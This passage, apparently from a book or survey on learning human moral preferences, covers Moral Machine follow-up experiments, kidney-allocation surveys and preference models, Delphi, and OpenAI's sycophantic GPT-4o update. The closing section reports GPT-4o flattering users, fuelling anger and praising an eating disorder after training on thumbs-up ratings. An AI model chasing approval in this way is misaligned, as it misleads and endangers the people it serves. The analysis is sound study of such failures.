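A method that searches millions of decisions for patterns will find some that arise by chance. The team therefore published its predictions before collecting data from 2,086 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person judged 28 dilemmas, five of which offered a choice between saving everyone and killing everyone. The team excluded anyone who chose to kill everyone more than once.

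The effect called criminal dehumanization came from dilemmas in which criminals faced animals. Adding a preference for humans over animals had improved the rule elsewhere, but made it overestimate how often people would save criminals. In the new experiment, people chose between a dog and either a criminal, a homeless man, an old man or an ordinary man. They saved the criminal 63% to 78% of the time, 9 to 24 percentage points less often than the other men in the same situation, and all 18 comparisons were statistically significant. But people would also choose this way if they simply gave criminals a low weight, which even the Utilitarian formula allows. The evidence that criminals lose the special protection of being human comes from the modelling, where a low weight alone did not fit the choices.

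Age of responsibility concerns children who cross illegally. In a weighted sum, adding a woman to both sides of a choice between a girl and an old woman changes nothing, because the two women cancel out. On the website, though, adding them changed people's choices when the girl's side was crossing illegally. With the car heading for the old woman, 72% of people saved the girl when she was alone, but only 61% saved the girl's side when a woman was added to each side. The team suggests that people excuse children for breaking the law but not the adults who accompany them. In the new experiment, three of the four predicted differences were significant, and the team found no difference in seven of the eight comparisons where it expected none.

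However, the published table shows the opposite difference, with 73% saving the girl when she was alone and 81% saving her side when a woman was with her. The text describes the effect in the expected direction, so the column headings are probably swapped. If they aren't, the experiment contradicts the explanation.

The last effect, asymmetric notions of responsibility, appears when there is no crossing signal. If the car was heading for a woman or an athlete, with a man or a large person on the other side, people saved the one in its path about as often as the average of the legal and illegal cases. If it was heading for the man or the large person, people treated that person almost like someone crossing illegally. For example, 14% saved a man in the car's path over a woman when there was no signal, compared with an average of 25% across the legal and illegal cases. All eight predictions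 held. The team tentatively suggests that people look for a reason to blame the person they would rather not save.

The new experiments show that several patterns from the website also occur among other people, at least when they see the same kind of drawings. The sizes of the preferences were less consistent between the two groups. When a criminal was crossing illegally in the car's path and a dog was on the other side, 37% of website visitors saved the criminal, compared with 63% of paid participants. For an ordinary man in the same position, the figures were 66% and 81%. A car that used weights from the website data would therefore go against the majority of the paid participants in some cases.

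### What the votes can justify

A better sample would measure people's preferences more accurately, but it would not show that a car should act on them. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) notes that Awad had called the survey's purpose purely descriptive, yet three of the people behind it also proposed using the data to automate decisions. Noothigattu and colleagues respond to this kind of concern by arguing that ethicists don't agree on the right principles either, so a society can fall back on combining its members' opinions, with ethical and legal principles taking priority where they exist. They call the system's decisions "credible", and *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) objects that credible decisions are not necessarily ethical.

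That paper also points out that the Moral Machine's characters have no race or ethnicity. The designers made an ethical choice to leave these out, so the result doesn't simply reflect what the public thinks. Noothigattu and colleagues themselves ask whether gender and profession should help determine who lives. *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, the Moral Machine team's article in Behavioral Scientist, gives public opinion a "modest yet valuable" role, under responsible oversight.

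Germany's 2017 rules for automated driving prohibit any distinction based on personal features such as age, so they would forbid much of what the models learned. Awad and colleagues don't think policymakers have to follow the public on this, but they expect a strong backlash when a car kills a child to spare an adult.

Agrawal and colleagues' rule is readable, which would help a regulator applying the German rules. Anyone can see that it contains a weight of −0.320 for homeless people when they face other humans, and can object to it. Deleting that weight would not be enough, because the rule also gives each homeless person a lower basic weight (0.208) than an ordinary man (0.339). The neural network predicts the same choices about as well, so it has probably learned a similar preference, but it has no single weight labelled with that preference for a regulator to find.

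## Repeated surveys and interviews on kidney allocation

Researchers who study how the public would allocate donated kidneys work with far fewer participants than the Moral Machine had, but ask each of them much more. Visitors to the Moral Machine answered about 14 questions each, and the site did not collect their reasons or check whether they would answer the same way a week later.

Some patients have a relative who is willing to donate a kidney but is incompatible with them. In a kidney exchange, these patient-donor pairs swap donors, and an algorithm looks for the swaps that allow the most transplants. Sometimes several sets of swaps allow the same number. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, fitted priority weights to the public's choices between patients and had the algorithm use them to break these ties.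 If two sets of swaps each provide 30 transplants and differ in only one patient, the patient with the higher weight gets the kidney.

Using such weights assumes that people have settled priorities and combine them in roughly a weighted sum. Several of the same researchers later tested both assumptions.

### What people say as they choose

Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 Americans in 2024 and asked them to imagine serving on a hospital committee that writes the rules for allocating kidneys. Participants said which features of a patient should count, then chose between patients in three pairs and explained their reasoning. In the first pair, two features the participant had called relevant favoured different patients. Everyone saw the same second and third pairs, which came from an earlier survey where people had often changed their answers. The interviewees disagreed with one another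 about these two pairs, with 14 choosing patient A in one and 12 in the other.

Ten of the 20 participants used thresholds or treated a feature in some other non-linear way. Three cared whether a patient had dependents, but not how many. One would not weigh one child losing a parent against two children losing a parent, because "the suffering is enormous in both situations". Others counted time on the waiting list only once it reached about five years. The interviewers had told everyone that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average, so this threshold came from the briefing and might have been different with other background information.

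Seven participants ignored small differences even in features they cared about. One disregarded a two-year difference in waiting time because one patient stood to gain five more years of life than the other. Some made one feature depend on another, for example by counting dependents only if they were young. When a choice was difficult, eight people relied on a single feature, while four gave each patient points and compared the totals. In the third pair, two people who each relied on a single feature chose different patients, because one went by years of life gained and the other by time on the waiting list.

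People also had different reasons for counting the same feature. Some gave patients lower priority for past drinking because it suggested they would not look after the new kidney. Others thought people who had contributed to their own illness should have lower priority. Both groups would give drinking a negative weight, so a model fitted to their choices could not distinguish them. They would probably disagree about a patient who once drank heavily but has recovered. A later survey used the feature "drinks per day before diagnosis", which would never reveal that disagreement.

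Four participants changed their views during the interview. One had said that the hours a patient could work after the transplant should not matter, but then treated them as a sign of quality of life when comparing one pair of patients. Two changed their minds about dependents when the interviewer asked for their reasons. Six were unsure of their judgements, and some wanted to know more about the patients. Someone who has to guess the missing facts may guess differently next time. A survey that requires a choice does not record this uncertainty. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) notes that earlier work on such choices had looked only at strict preferences. It studies indecision, using patients who differ in age, drinking and number of young dependents.

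### What people wanted from an AI system

Thirteen of the 20 participants thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, and 17 wanted it used cautiously, with a good deal of human oversight. One participant objected that AI systems "don't have my thought process" and might rank patients by priorities the participant did not share. Cousins and colleagues quote this person to argue that a model should reproduce how people decide as well as what they decide.

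Other participants hoped for the opposite. Three suspected that their own judgement was biased, for instance because being a parent made them favour patients with children, and imagined that an AI system would be more objective. Another liked the idea that a computer could do "the cold math", so that nobody would have to feel guilty about the result. A model that faithfully copied these people's reasoning would also copy the biases and reactions they wanted to escape. Whether a developer should build a model that copies a person's reasoning or one that avoids these biases and reactions depends on what the person wants the system for, which a list of their choices doesn't show.

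### Asking the same question ten times

Interviews with 20 people can show that some of them change their minds, but not how often. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, therefore surveyed people in up to five sessions, about two days apart. In each session, participants judged 60 pairs of patients described by eight features, including dependents, years of life gained, past crimes and the chance that the body would reject the kidney. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session. The team shuffled the features and swapped the patients' positions so that participants would not recognise the repeats.

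Of the 1,410 participants, 404 completed at least three sessions without failing an attention check, and 132 completed all five. The results describe those 404. They are probably more patient than the people who dropped out, so the general public may be less consistent than the figures suggest.

The six repeated pairs varied in how much the features conflicted. In one of the two simplest, patient A would gain 15 years of life and patient B 10, but B did better on the other seven features. In two others, two features favoured each patient and the rest were equal. In the last two, four features favoured each patient.

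The team recorded how often each person departed from their usual answer to a pair. The average ranged from about 6% to 20%, depending on the pair, and was higher where more features conflicted. A rate of 20% is more inconsistent than it may sound, because if someone gives their usual answer eight times out of ten, two of those ten answers picked at random have a 36% chance of differing. A person who tossed a coin every time would score only about 38% on average over ten showings, because whichever side came up more often would count as the usual answer.

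Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, had already used this design on a smaller scale. They ran ten sessions, with 15 people in one study and 40 in another, and described each patient by only four or five features. They too found that people changed their answers more often on choices that seemed difficult. In both surveys, individuals contradicted themselves on the same pairs that divided the participants. The larger survey gives a better idea of how common instability is, but the smaller one is better for studying how individuals decide because it collected more than 300 usable answers per person.

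A person can also change how they weigh the features without reversing many answers. To measure this, Keswani and colleagues fitted a logistic model to each person's answers from each session, then compared the same person's models on their predictions for 10,000 random pairs of patients. They corrected the rate of agreement for chance. If two models agreed on 85% of the pairs and chance alone would produce 50%, the score would be (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70. The scores fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (rank correlation −0.12).

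The team then divided the participants at the median of each measure:

| Group | People |
|---|---|
| Stable answers, stable model | 147 |
| Stable answers, unstable model | 49 |
| Unstable answers, stable model | 55 |
| Unstable answers, unstable model | 153 |

"Unstable" here means less stable than the median participant, so about half the participants would be labelled unstable on each measure however consistent everyone was. Still, the groups differed in how well a model could predict their answers. With a separate small neural network for each person, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher in the last group than in the first. The gap was 5 points with a single GPT-2 model trained on everyone's answers, but that model made more errors in every group.

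Part of this extra error is unavoidable. If someone gives their usual answer to a question 80% of the time, even a model that always predicts that answer will be wrong 20% of the time. The higher error rates therefore don't prove that the models missed something about the unstable group's values.

### Changes of mind and noise

Anyone building a system from these answers has to decide which changes in them to take seriously. The system should reflect a change that came from a person thinking harder about the patients, but not one that came from being tired or distracted.

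Keswani and colleagues argue that the instability is more than random noise, because it is associated with harder pairs, longer response times and the use of more features. The link with harder pairs is weak evidence for this, because constant values plus noise would also produce it. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, a person whose values never change will still contradict themselves more often when two patients' scores are close. They choose the patient with the lower score 40% of the time when the scores differ by 0.4, but only 5% of the time when they differ by 3. Noise can also make people appear to use more features than they do, because a model fitted to 60 erratic answers tends to give some weight to features that had no influence.

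Trends over time are better evidence, since constant noise would affect every session equally. In three of the four tests, for people who were unstable on both measures, a model fitted to one session made more errors the further ahead it predicted. People with stable answers also changed, as their choices depended more and more on whichever feature mattered most to them.

Each session took about 22 minutes, so people who came to rely on one feature may have got tired of reading all eight. Or they may have started without clear priorities and worked them out by choosing. Keswani and colleagues point out that the early answers would be the better guide if people were getting tired, and the late ones if they were working out their priorities.

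Suppose someone chooses patient A in the first three sessions and patient B in the last two. A method that treats every change as noise will learn A, the majority choice, while one that gives recent answers extra weight may learn B. B is correct if the person has come to believe that dependents matter more than they first thought, as some interviewees did, but A is correct if they have stopped reading most of the features. The recorded choices are the same in both cases, so deciding between the two explanations requires a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described.

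Each repeated pair came up twice per session, which allows a partial check of whether changed answers reflect noise or a lasting change. If the changes were pure noise, two answers from the same session would differ as often as two from different sessions. If a participant had changed their mind for good, answers within a session would usually agree, and the differences would appear between sessions. The team's stability score pools all the answers, so it doesn't separate these patterns. The check also couldn't distinguish a considered change of mind from a lasting loss of interest.

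Keswani and colleagues recommend collecting people's reasons along with their choices, and suggest pointing out inconsistent answers to the people who gave them. Dropping inconsistent people from the data instead would be a mistake, because the participants with the least stable answers also seemed to consider the most features. If that impression is right, a project that removes its least consistent evaluators, as Ghafouri and colleagues did in their test on harmfulness ratings, will end up with a larger share of people who decide by one or two features.

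### Editing a feature before weighing it

Instability limits how well any model can predict people. Thresholds are a separate problem for a weighted sum, even when people apply them consistently.

A person who cares only whether a patient has any dependents is indifferent between a patient with four and a patient with one, so each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A linear model with a weight of 0.5 per dependent computes a difference of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 and predicts an 82% chance that the person chooses the patient with four. The same model predicts only a 62% chance that the person chooses a patient with one dependent over a patient with none, even though the person does have a preference in that case.

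Changing the weight doesn't solve this. Suppose the person chooses a patient with one dependent over a patient with none 88% of the time, and the data contain equal numbers of the two comparisons. The best-fitting weight is then about 0.15, which predicts 54% for this comparison instead of 88%, and 61% for the other instead of 50%.

Cousins and colleagues developed a model with two stages, which they published in its final form in 2026. In the first stage, an editing rule turns each feature of each patient into a number. In the second, a combining rule compares the edited numbers and produces a choice. The usual form is

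P(A over B) = σ( Σᵢ [hᵢ(aᵢ) − hᵢ(bᵢ)] )

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the two patients' values on feature i, hᵢ is the editing rule for that feature, and σ is an S-shaped function such as the logistic. If every editing rule multiplies by a weight, this is the usual weighted sum. For the person above, the rule for dependents is h = 0 for none and h = 2 for any other number. The model then gives an 88% chance of choosing a patient with one dependent over a patient with none, and a 50% chance of choosing a patient with four over a patient with one, which matches this person exactly.

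An editing rule can also ignore a feature, or let it count for less and less as it grows. The rule for one feature may depend on the value of another, which Cousins and colleagues call the context. For example, years of life gained might count only for patients without dependents. The program learns the rules by adjusting the number assigned to each possible value until its predictions fit the person's choices. In the kidney experiments, the team required the numbers in each rule to either rise throughout or fall throughout. Most features had only three possible values, so their rules were just three numbers each and easy to draw as lines on a chart.

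### The axioms

Cousins and colleagues didn't choose this form only because it resembles what people say. They also derived it from five axioms, or basic assumptions about choices:

1. **Complementarity:** the order of the two options makes no difference, so the chance of choosing A over B and the chance of choosing B over A add up to 1.
2. **Weak transitivity:** the chances for A against B and for B against C are enough to work out the chance for A against C.
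3. **Codomain span:** for any option and any probability between 0 and 1, there is another option that the first would beat with exactly that probability.
4. **Noninteractive compositionality:** if two features of an option change, the effect of both changes together follows from the effect of each one alone.
5. **Conditionally interactive compositionality:** the same holds for all features outside the context, but the context features may affect how the others count.

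The first three axioms imply that each option has a single score, and that the chance of choosing one option over another is an S-shaped function of the difference between their scores. If the curve is logistic, odds multiply along a chain. For example, if a person chooses A over B 60% of the time and B over C 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 for each pair, so the odds of choosing A over C are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, or a 69% chance. Adding the fourth axiom splits the score into a separate term for each feature. Replacing the fourth axiom with the fifth lets those terms vary with the context. None of the axioms requires the terms to be linear, so using a weighted sum takes an extra assumption.

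The third axiom can't be literally true of the kidney data. Four features with three values each give only 81 possible patients, far too few to produce every probability. Cousins and colleagues call the axiom a technical condition, and it does little harm as an idealisation.

The second axiom, weak transitivity, rules out ignoring small differences, as seven of the interviewees did. Suppose one of them ignores differences of up to two years in waiting time but counts larger ones, and three otherwise identical patients have waited six, four and two years. The person is indifferent between the first and second patients, and between the second and third, so the chance of choosing either patient in each pair is 50%. Under weak transitivity, these two chances determine the chance of choosing the first patient over the third. It must be 50%, as it would be for three identical patients, who would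 give the same two chances. But the person prefers the first patient, who has waited four years longer than the third.

An editing rule can't capture this habit, because it edits one patient's waiting time without reference to the other's. Tallying, which means counting how many features favour each patient, causes a similar problem because it can produce a cycle. With three features, patient A can beat B on two, B can beat C on two, and C can beat A on two. No set of scores for the individual patients can reproduce those choices.

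Cousins and colleagues acknowledge that people often break such axioms. They say the axioms describe an ideal process, the one a person would want to follow without outside constraints, and they ask whether a system should match that ideal or what people really do. The ideal has some appeal for tallying, since few people would want an allocation rule that ranks patient A above B, B above C, and C above A. The case for the ideal is less clear for small differences, because the interviewees who ignored them did so deliberately. A doctor who knows that years of life gained are only an estimate might well do the same.

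### Predicting real and simulated people

Cousins and colleagues tested the model on the answers from Boerstler and colleagues' two studies and on five simulated people, whose rules they took from the interviews. They fitted a separate model to each person, using 70% of the answers for training and the rest for testing. The average accuracies were:

| Model | Study One (15 people) | Study Two (40 people) | Simulated people |
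|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic regression | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Random forest (many trees combined) | 86% | 85% | 87% |
| Single decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

The two-stage model and logistic regression perform almost equally well on real people's answers. The networks probably had too few answers to train on, only about 230 to 270 per person, as with small samples of the Moral Machine data.

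People may have thresholds even though the models tied in accuracy. When a person is indifferent between two patients, any prediction is right half the time, so a linear model is no less accurate for wrongly favouring the patient with more dependents. This error lowers accuracy only when the extra weight on dependents outweighs something the person does care about. The data also included few cases where a threshold could matter. Patients in Study One had zero, one or two dependents, and only two of the nine possible combinations pair a patient who has one dependent with a patient who has two. A survey with patients who had up to six dependents would be a much better test.

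For one participant in Study One, the more flexible two-stage model showed two patterns that logistic regression missed. In that model, the step from no dependents to one mattered much more than the step from one to two, and years of life gained counted only for patients without dependents. Logistic regression did find which features mattered most. The two-stage model was right 78% of the time, logistic regression 76% and a decision tree 70%. The difference between the first two is smaller than the variation between test runs, so accuracy gives little reason to prefer the two-stage model over logistic regression.

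Simulating people let the team compare the learned rules with the true ones. One simulated person gave a point to the patient who would gain more years of life, a point to any patient with dependents and a point to any patient who had waited more than six years, then added random noise before choosing. The two-stage model put the jumps in the right places, at one dependent and at six years. Yet it was only slightly more accurate than logistic regression (76% against 74%), so a model can get the shape of a rule wrong and lose very little accuracy.

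The two-stage model beat logistic regression and the neural network on four of the five simulated people. The exception was the person who decided purely by tallying, as expected from the circle problem.

### Whether a matching model matches the reasoning

A model could predict every choice a person makes, and its editing rules could match the person's own account, yet it could still be wrong about how the person decides. For example, one person might always prefer the patient with dependents and consider life gained only to break ties, while another might give 5 points for having dependents and 1 point for each decade of life gained. In Study One, patients gained between one and three decades, so life gained could never outweigh dependents and the two would agree on every pair. They would disagree only if a patient without dependents stood to gain over five decades more than one with dependents.

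Asking people how they made their decisions has problems too. Participants who finished all five sessions of the repeated survey also rated how much each feature had influenced them, and Keswani and colleagues compared these ratings with each feature's importance in the fitted models. The gap was largest among people with stable answers, although the difference between the groups was only borderline significant. The gap was apparently larger for these people because they relied on few features but said that more had influenced them. Some may have overestimated how much they took into account. Others may have been right, because a feature that someone uses only to break ties will rarely change a choice, so a fitted model will give it little importance. The fitted model is also an approximation, so a mismatch doesn't show whether the person's rating or the model is wrong.

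The interviews had a similar difficulty. When Keswani and colleagues showed participants five descriptions of decision strategies, many chose "assign weights and compare the totals" as the closest to their own. They could say which features weighed more, but not by how much. Many also confused the strategy they had used with the policy they would recommend. The researchers learned more from the reasons people gave while choosing, but note that this method could not detect considerations people left unsaid.

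The rules in the tests on simulated people came from the interviews. The tests therefore show that the two-stage model can recover the kind of rule people report, but not that real people follow those rules.

New predictions would be a stronger test. If the line for dependents is flat after one, the person should be indifferent between a patient with one dependent and a patient with five, while a linear model predicts a strong preference. A researcher could ask the person to compare those two patients. Indifference would be stronger evidence than another percentage point of accuracy on the old questions, though it wouldn't prove that the person reasons in two stages.

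A researcher could also show the person the line. Cousins and colleagues say that such user studies are still needed to find out how well people understand and trust the models. An earlier version of their paper adds that people use some shortcuts only because they are tired or because of how a question is framed, and that a system that assists them shouldn't copy those. A readable model would let the person find such a shortcut and replace it with a rule they prefer.

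People can check a model this way even if it doesn't match their reasoning. Suppose someone looks at the flat line and objects that five children should count for more than one. Even if the line describes their past choices perfectly, they would not want a kidney exchange to use it to break ties.

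## Two public systems: Delphi and GPT-4o

Delphi and GPT-4o had to answer whatever the public typed. By contrast, the people who chose between kidney patients saw only the features that researchers had picked, and the models fitted to their choices were not used outside the laboratory. In both public systems, serious faults that the developers' tests had missed came to light within days. The evidence comes from case reports, and people share a system's worst answers far more than its ordinary ones, so it shows that a failure can happen, and sometimes how, but not how often.

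### What Delphi learned from

The Allen Institute for AI put Delphi online in October 2021. A visitor typed in an action, such as "helping a friend", and Delphi returned a short verdict, such as "it's good". In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) describe its training data, a set of 1.7 million examples they call the Commonsense Norm Bank. Most of the examples come from an earlier dataset, Social Chemistry, for which crowdworkers read short situations and wrote rules of thumb such as "it's rude to run the blender at 5am". Many of the situations came from an advice column or from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Smaller datasets added short stories, offensive social media posts and everyday actions that people rarely disagree about.

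The 1.7 million examples come from far fewer human judgements. The team turned each rule of thumb into several examples by rephrasing it as a question, adding the situation or reversing the verdict. For example, "It's okay to turn down trips you don't want to attend" also became "It's wrong to turn down trips you don't want to attend", with "No, it's ok" as the correct answer. About 1.45 million of the examples come from 292,000 rules of thumb, or roughly five for each. The variations help a model handle different phrasings, but they add no new moral opinions. According to the journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), the judgements came mainly from educated, white crowdworkers in the United States.

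Delphi is a language model with 11 billion parameters. Google first trained it on general text, and other researchers then trained it on common-sense questions. After further training on the Norm Bank, it sorts an action into one of three classes (good, discretionary or bad) and adds a phrase such as "it's rude". It can also output agreement or disagreement with a moral statement.

### What 92.8% measures

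Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi matches crowdworkers' judgements 92.8% of the time on examples it has not seen. That figure is the average of the two results in the last row of this table. For those results, three crowdworkers read each of Delphi's answers and voted on whether it was plausible. People are more likely to find an answer plausible than to give the same answer independently.

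| Test | Judging actions | Judging statements |
|---|---|---|
| Three classes | 80.4% | – |
| Two classes | 93.5% | 98.0% |
| Always giving the most common of the two classes | 66.1% | 50.0% |
| Crowdworkers find the answer plausible | 91.2% | 94.3% |

The two-class test for actions counts "good" and "discretionary" as the same answer, which removes about two thirds of Delphi's errors. Merging the two is reasonable for an action like eating an apple, which some people would call good and others a matter of taste. The high score for statements is less impressive than it looks, because half of them are reversed rules of thumb, and a model can do well by recognising the reversal.

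GPT-3 scored 82.8% when its prompt included 30 examples, and GPT-4 scored 79.5% without any. Both models are now outdated. The comparison also favours Delphi, which had learned from well over a million examples in the same format and from the same kind of people. The result shows that training on these judgements helps a model predict similar ones, which is a narrower achievement than better moral judgement.

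A better test used 259 situations that the team wrote by hand, adding context step by step. Delphi was right 88.7% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the better of two GPT-3 versions. It judged killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. These judgments fit moral particularism, and Delphi made them without anyone listing the exceptions in advance.

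### What the public found

The Delphi demonstration had received more than four million queries by the time the team revised its first paper. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that visitors found it fairly easy to get racist, sexist or pro-genocidal verdicts. A disclaimer appeared on the website within days, and soon afterwards visitors had to tick three boxes before asking a question.

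Small changes in wording could change Delphi's verdict. It rated "becoming a robot" as bad but "becoming a cyborg" as acceptable, according to Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* Spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children was okay, but spending $15 billion was wasteful. Someone could defend these distinctions because each pair describes different things. That defense is harder to make for an example in the journal article, where Delphi classed "Mass genocide for greater good" as neutral but "Mass genocide in the name of the greater good" as negative.

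The team also tested 8,094 statements that combined 38 human rights with 213 groups of people. Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of them, or about 105, most often when they concerned poor or homeless people. When the team changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the disagreements fell to about 15. This change alters the meaning, though, because "poor people have the right to own property" can be read as a claim about how the world is.

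Nobody could have predicted the genocide verdict from Delphi's high accuracy on the Norm Bank, because the test examples came from the same sources as the training examples, which were full of ignored phone calls and noisy neighbours. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the Norm Bank contained too few questions about terrible acts with supposed benefits. Visitors to the website, which was called a moral oracle, tried such questions almost at once. The team also knew of weaknesses in more everyday cases. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* quotes the team admitting that Delphi struggled with unlawful actions. Their example was that being in a hurry should never make it acceptable to run a red light.

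### Whether averaging judgements is learning ethics

The month after the launch, a group of language researchers published a criticism of Delphi, *A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021). They compare Delphi to a famous contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox. The average guess was very close, and anyone could check it by weighing the ox. Moral questions have no such check, so averaging people's answers shows only what they think on average. Their example is discrimination against Roma people, which majorities in some parts of Europe support. A model trained on those majorities' opinions would learn to approve of it.

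Their revised paper, *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022), adds that societies have changed their moral views through disagreement, as with slavery. People can only argue with a norm if they can see what it is, and a model that outputs verdicts doesn't show the norms behind them. People also can't hold anyone responsible for a verdict, because the crowdworkers never saw the new question and the developers say the opinions aren't theirs. The group also objects that many of the judgements aren't about morality. For example, Delphi called drinking soy milk "bad" for someone with a soy allergy, which is medical advice.

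Jiang and colleagues reply that Delphi is descriptive, meaning that it predicts what people would say about an action, whether or not they are right. They take the idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 looking for common patterns in many people's judgements of particular cases. On the soy milk, they cite psychologists who doubt that a clear line separates moral norms from other social norms.

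The reply is a good defence of collecting the data but a weaker defence of the system. A description of what people think would report that, for example, 70% of American crowdworkers consider an action rude. Delphi outputs only "it's rude", so a visitor can't tell whether one person in twenty disagrees or nearly half do. Talat and colleagues argue that such a verdict is normative whatever its makers intend, because calling an action wrong tells people not to do it. The human-rights test supports their argument, because the team counted every disagreement with a right as an error, which requires a standard that doesn't come from the crowd. If Delphi only described opinion, its disagreement with some rights might accurately describe the views of the people it learned from.

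Jiang and colleagues accept that a crowd can share prejudices. So did Rawls, who later argued that general principles and particular judgements must correct each other. Using principles to correct judgements answers the objection about Roma people in theory, but somebody has to choose the principles. Talat and colleagues say crowdsourcing hides that responsibility.

### Adding explicit principles

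The team tried two corrections. For Delphi+, the team took 78,131 queries from the demonstration, many of them about gender, race or other identities, and paid people to correct the answers. Disagreement with the human-rights statements fell from 1.3% to 0.7%. Crowd workers still supplied the corrections, but the researchers chose the questions.

The other system, Delphi-Hybrid, adds ten principles from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill" and "do not cause pain". It works in four steps:

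1. GPT-3 writes paraphrases of the user's sentence, and a parser splits the sentence into parts.
2. Delphi judges the sentence, the paraphrases and the parts separately.
3. A set of rules based on Gert's principles produces further verdicts.
4. A solver looks for contradictions, discards some of the verdicts and takes a majority vote among the rest.

Delphi's neutral verdict on "Mass genocide for greater good" conflicted with its verdicts on two paraphrases and with several of the rules, and the final answer was negative. The hybrid was 3.7 percentage points more accurate than Delphi on difficult queries from the demonstration, but 2 points less accurate on the Norm Bank.

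The principles are weaker than the name "constraint" suggests. The solver gains 3 points for keeping one of Delphi's verdicts on the whole sentence, 1 point for keeping a rule's verdict and 1 point for each contradiction it removes. If the two kinds of verdict conflict and nothing else affects the score, the solver keeps Delphi's verdict because it is worth more points. "Do not kill" is therefore one consideration among many rather than a prohibition.

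It is also hard to see when a principle applies. Another language model predicts the causes and effects of the event described in the sentence, and the program counts morally important words in those predictions. So although the principles are easy to read, whether an act counts as killing depends on a model that is hard to interpret. MedEthEx also separated a readable principle from the scoring of cases, but a person did the scoring. The hybrid still lets a developer trace a bad answer to the verdicts behind it and change a rule, which is impossible with Delphi alone.

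### Whether a readable norm would have exposed Delphi's faults

A summary of what Delphi had learned probably would not have contained a sentence such as "a good purpose can make any act acceptable", though such a sentence would have alarmed anyone who read it before the launch. A summary that fitted the Norm Bank well would mostly have been about consideration for friends, relatives and neighbours, and it could have been accurate for more than nine in ten examples without mentioning genocide.

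The two genocide sentences describe the same act, so no written norm about conduct could have predicted both verdicts. To catch this inconsistency, the developers needed to enter many paraphrases of the same question and count how often the verdict changed, which takes little effort. The hybrid does something similar each time it answers. A readable norm would have been more useful in the soy milk case, because anyone who read "bad means immoral, rude, unhealthy or dangerous" would have known not to treat Delphi's verdicts as purely moral ones.

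Outsiders can investigate much of this themselves. Jiang and colleagues share the Norm Bank with researchers who fill in a form, and invite them to request the trained model. But no one can tell from the public record what share of the four million answers were bad, because the examples in the press came from people looking for bad ones. The website also switched to Delphi+, so a verdict saved in October 2021 may have come from a different version than a later visitor used.

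### How GPT-4o became a flatterer

Delphi learned from people judging somebody else's behaviour, whereas the users whose ratings helped train GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, were judging replies to their own messages.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made it sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, citing Bloomberg, describes a test in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger at the request of someone pretending to have an eating disorder.

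OpenAI published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, which appeared while the company was still working on fixes, it blamed the problem on paying too much attention to short-term feedback. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called this explanation "relatively thin" and much preferred the second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), which explains how the company trains and tests its updates.

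During training, a model writes replies and several reward signals score them. Some signals measure whether a reply is correct or safe, and others measure whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

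A signal can lose influence in this way even if nobody alters it. Suppose a user describes a poor business plan. A candid reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. These numbers are invented because OpenAI has not published the real ones.

| Weight on main signal | Weight on thumbs signal | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|---|
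| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The main signal scores the candid reply higher in both rows. Once the thumbs signal has more than a third of the weight, the flattering reply gets the higher total score, and training makes flattering replies more common.

A thumbs-up accurately records that a person liked a reply, usually just after reading it, but people often like being told that they are right, and the rating can't reflect whether the business failed a year later. As with the robot hand, training produced behavior that won approval and that the labels could not distinguish from good work. The robot had plainly failed at its task, whereas some users do want encouragement, and a supportive reply is often the right one. GPT-4o's error was that it was too supportive and supported things it shouldn't have.

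The thumbs signal may not have been the only cause. OpenAI had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory and fresher data. It says that memory made the flattery worse in some cases, and it calls its explanation an early assessment.

### What the tests measured and what the testers noticed

Before the release, OpenAI ran automatic tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality, as well as safety tests that mostly concerned malicious users. Its own experts also spent time talking to the model. Finally, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people react to two versions of a product.

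The automatic tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk and had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. The A/B test was unlikely to reveal sycophancy either. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the new signal had trained the model to improve, so a model that had learned to flatter would probably do well.

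Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were mostly worried about tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over these impressions and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

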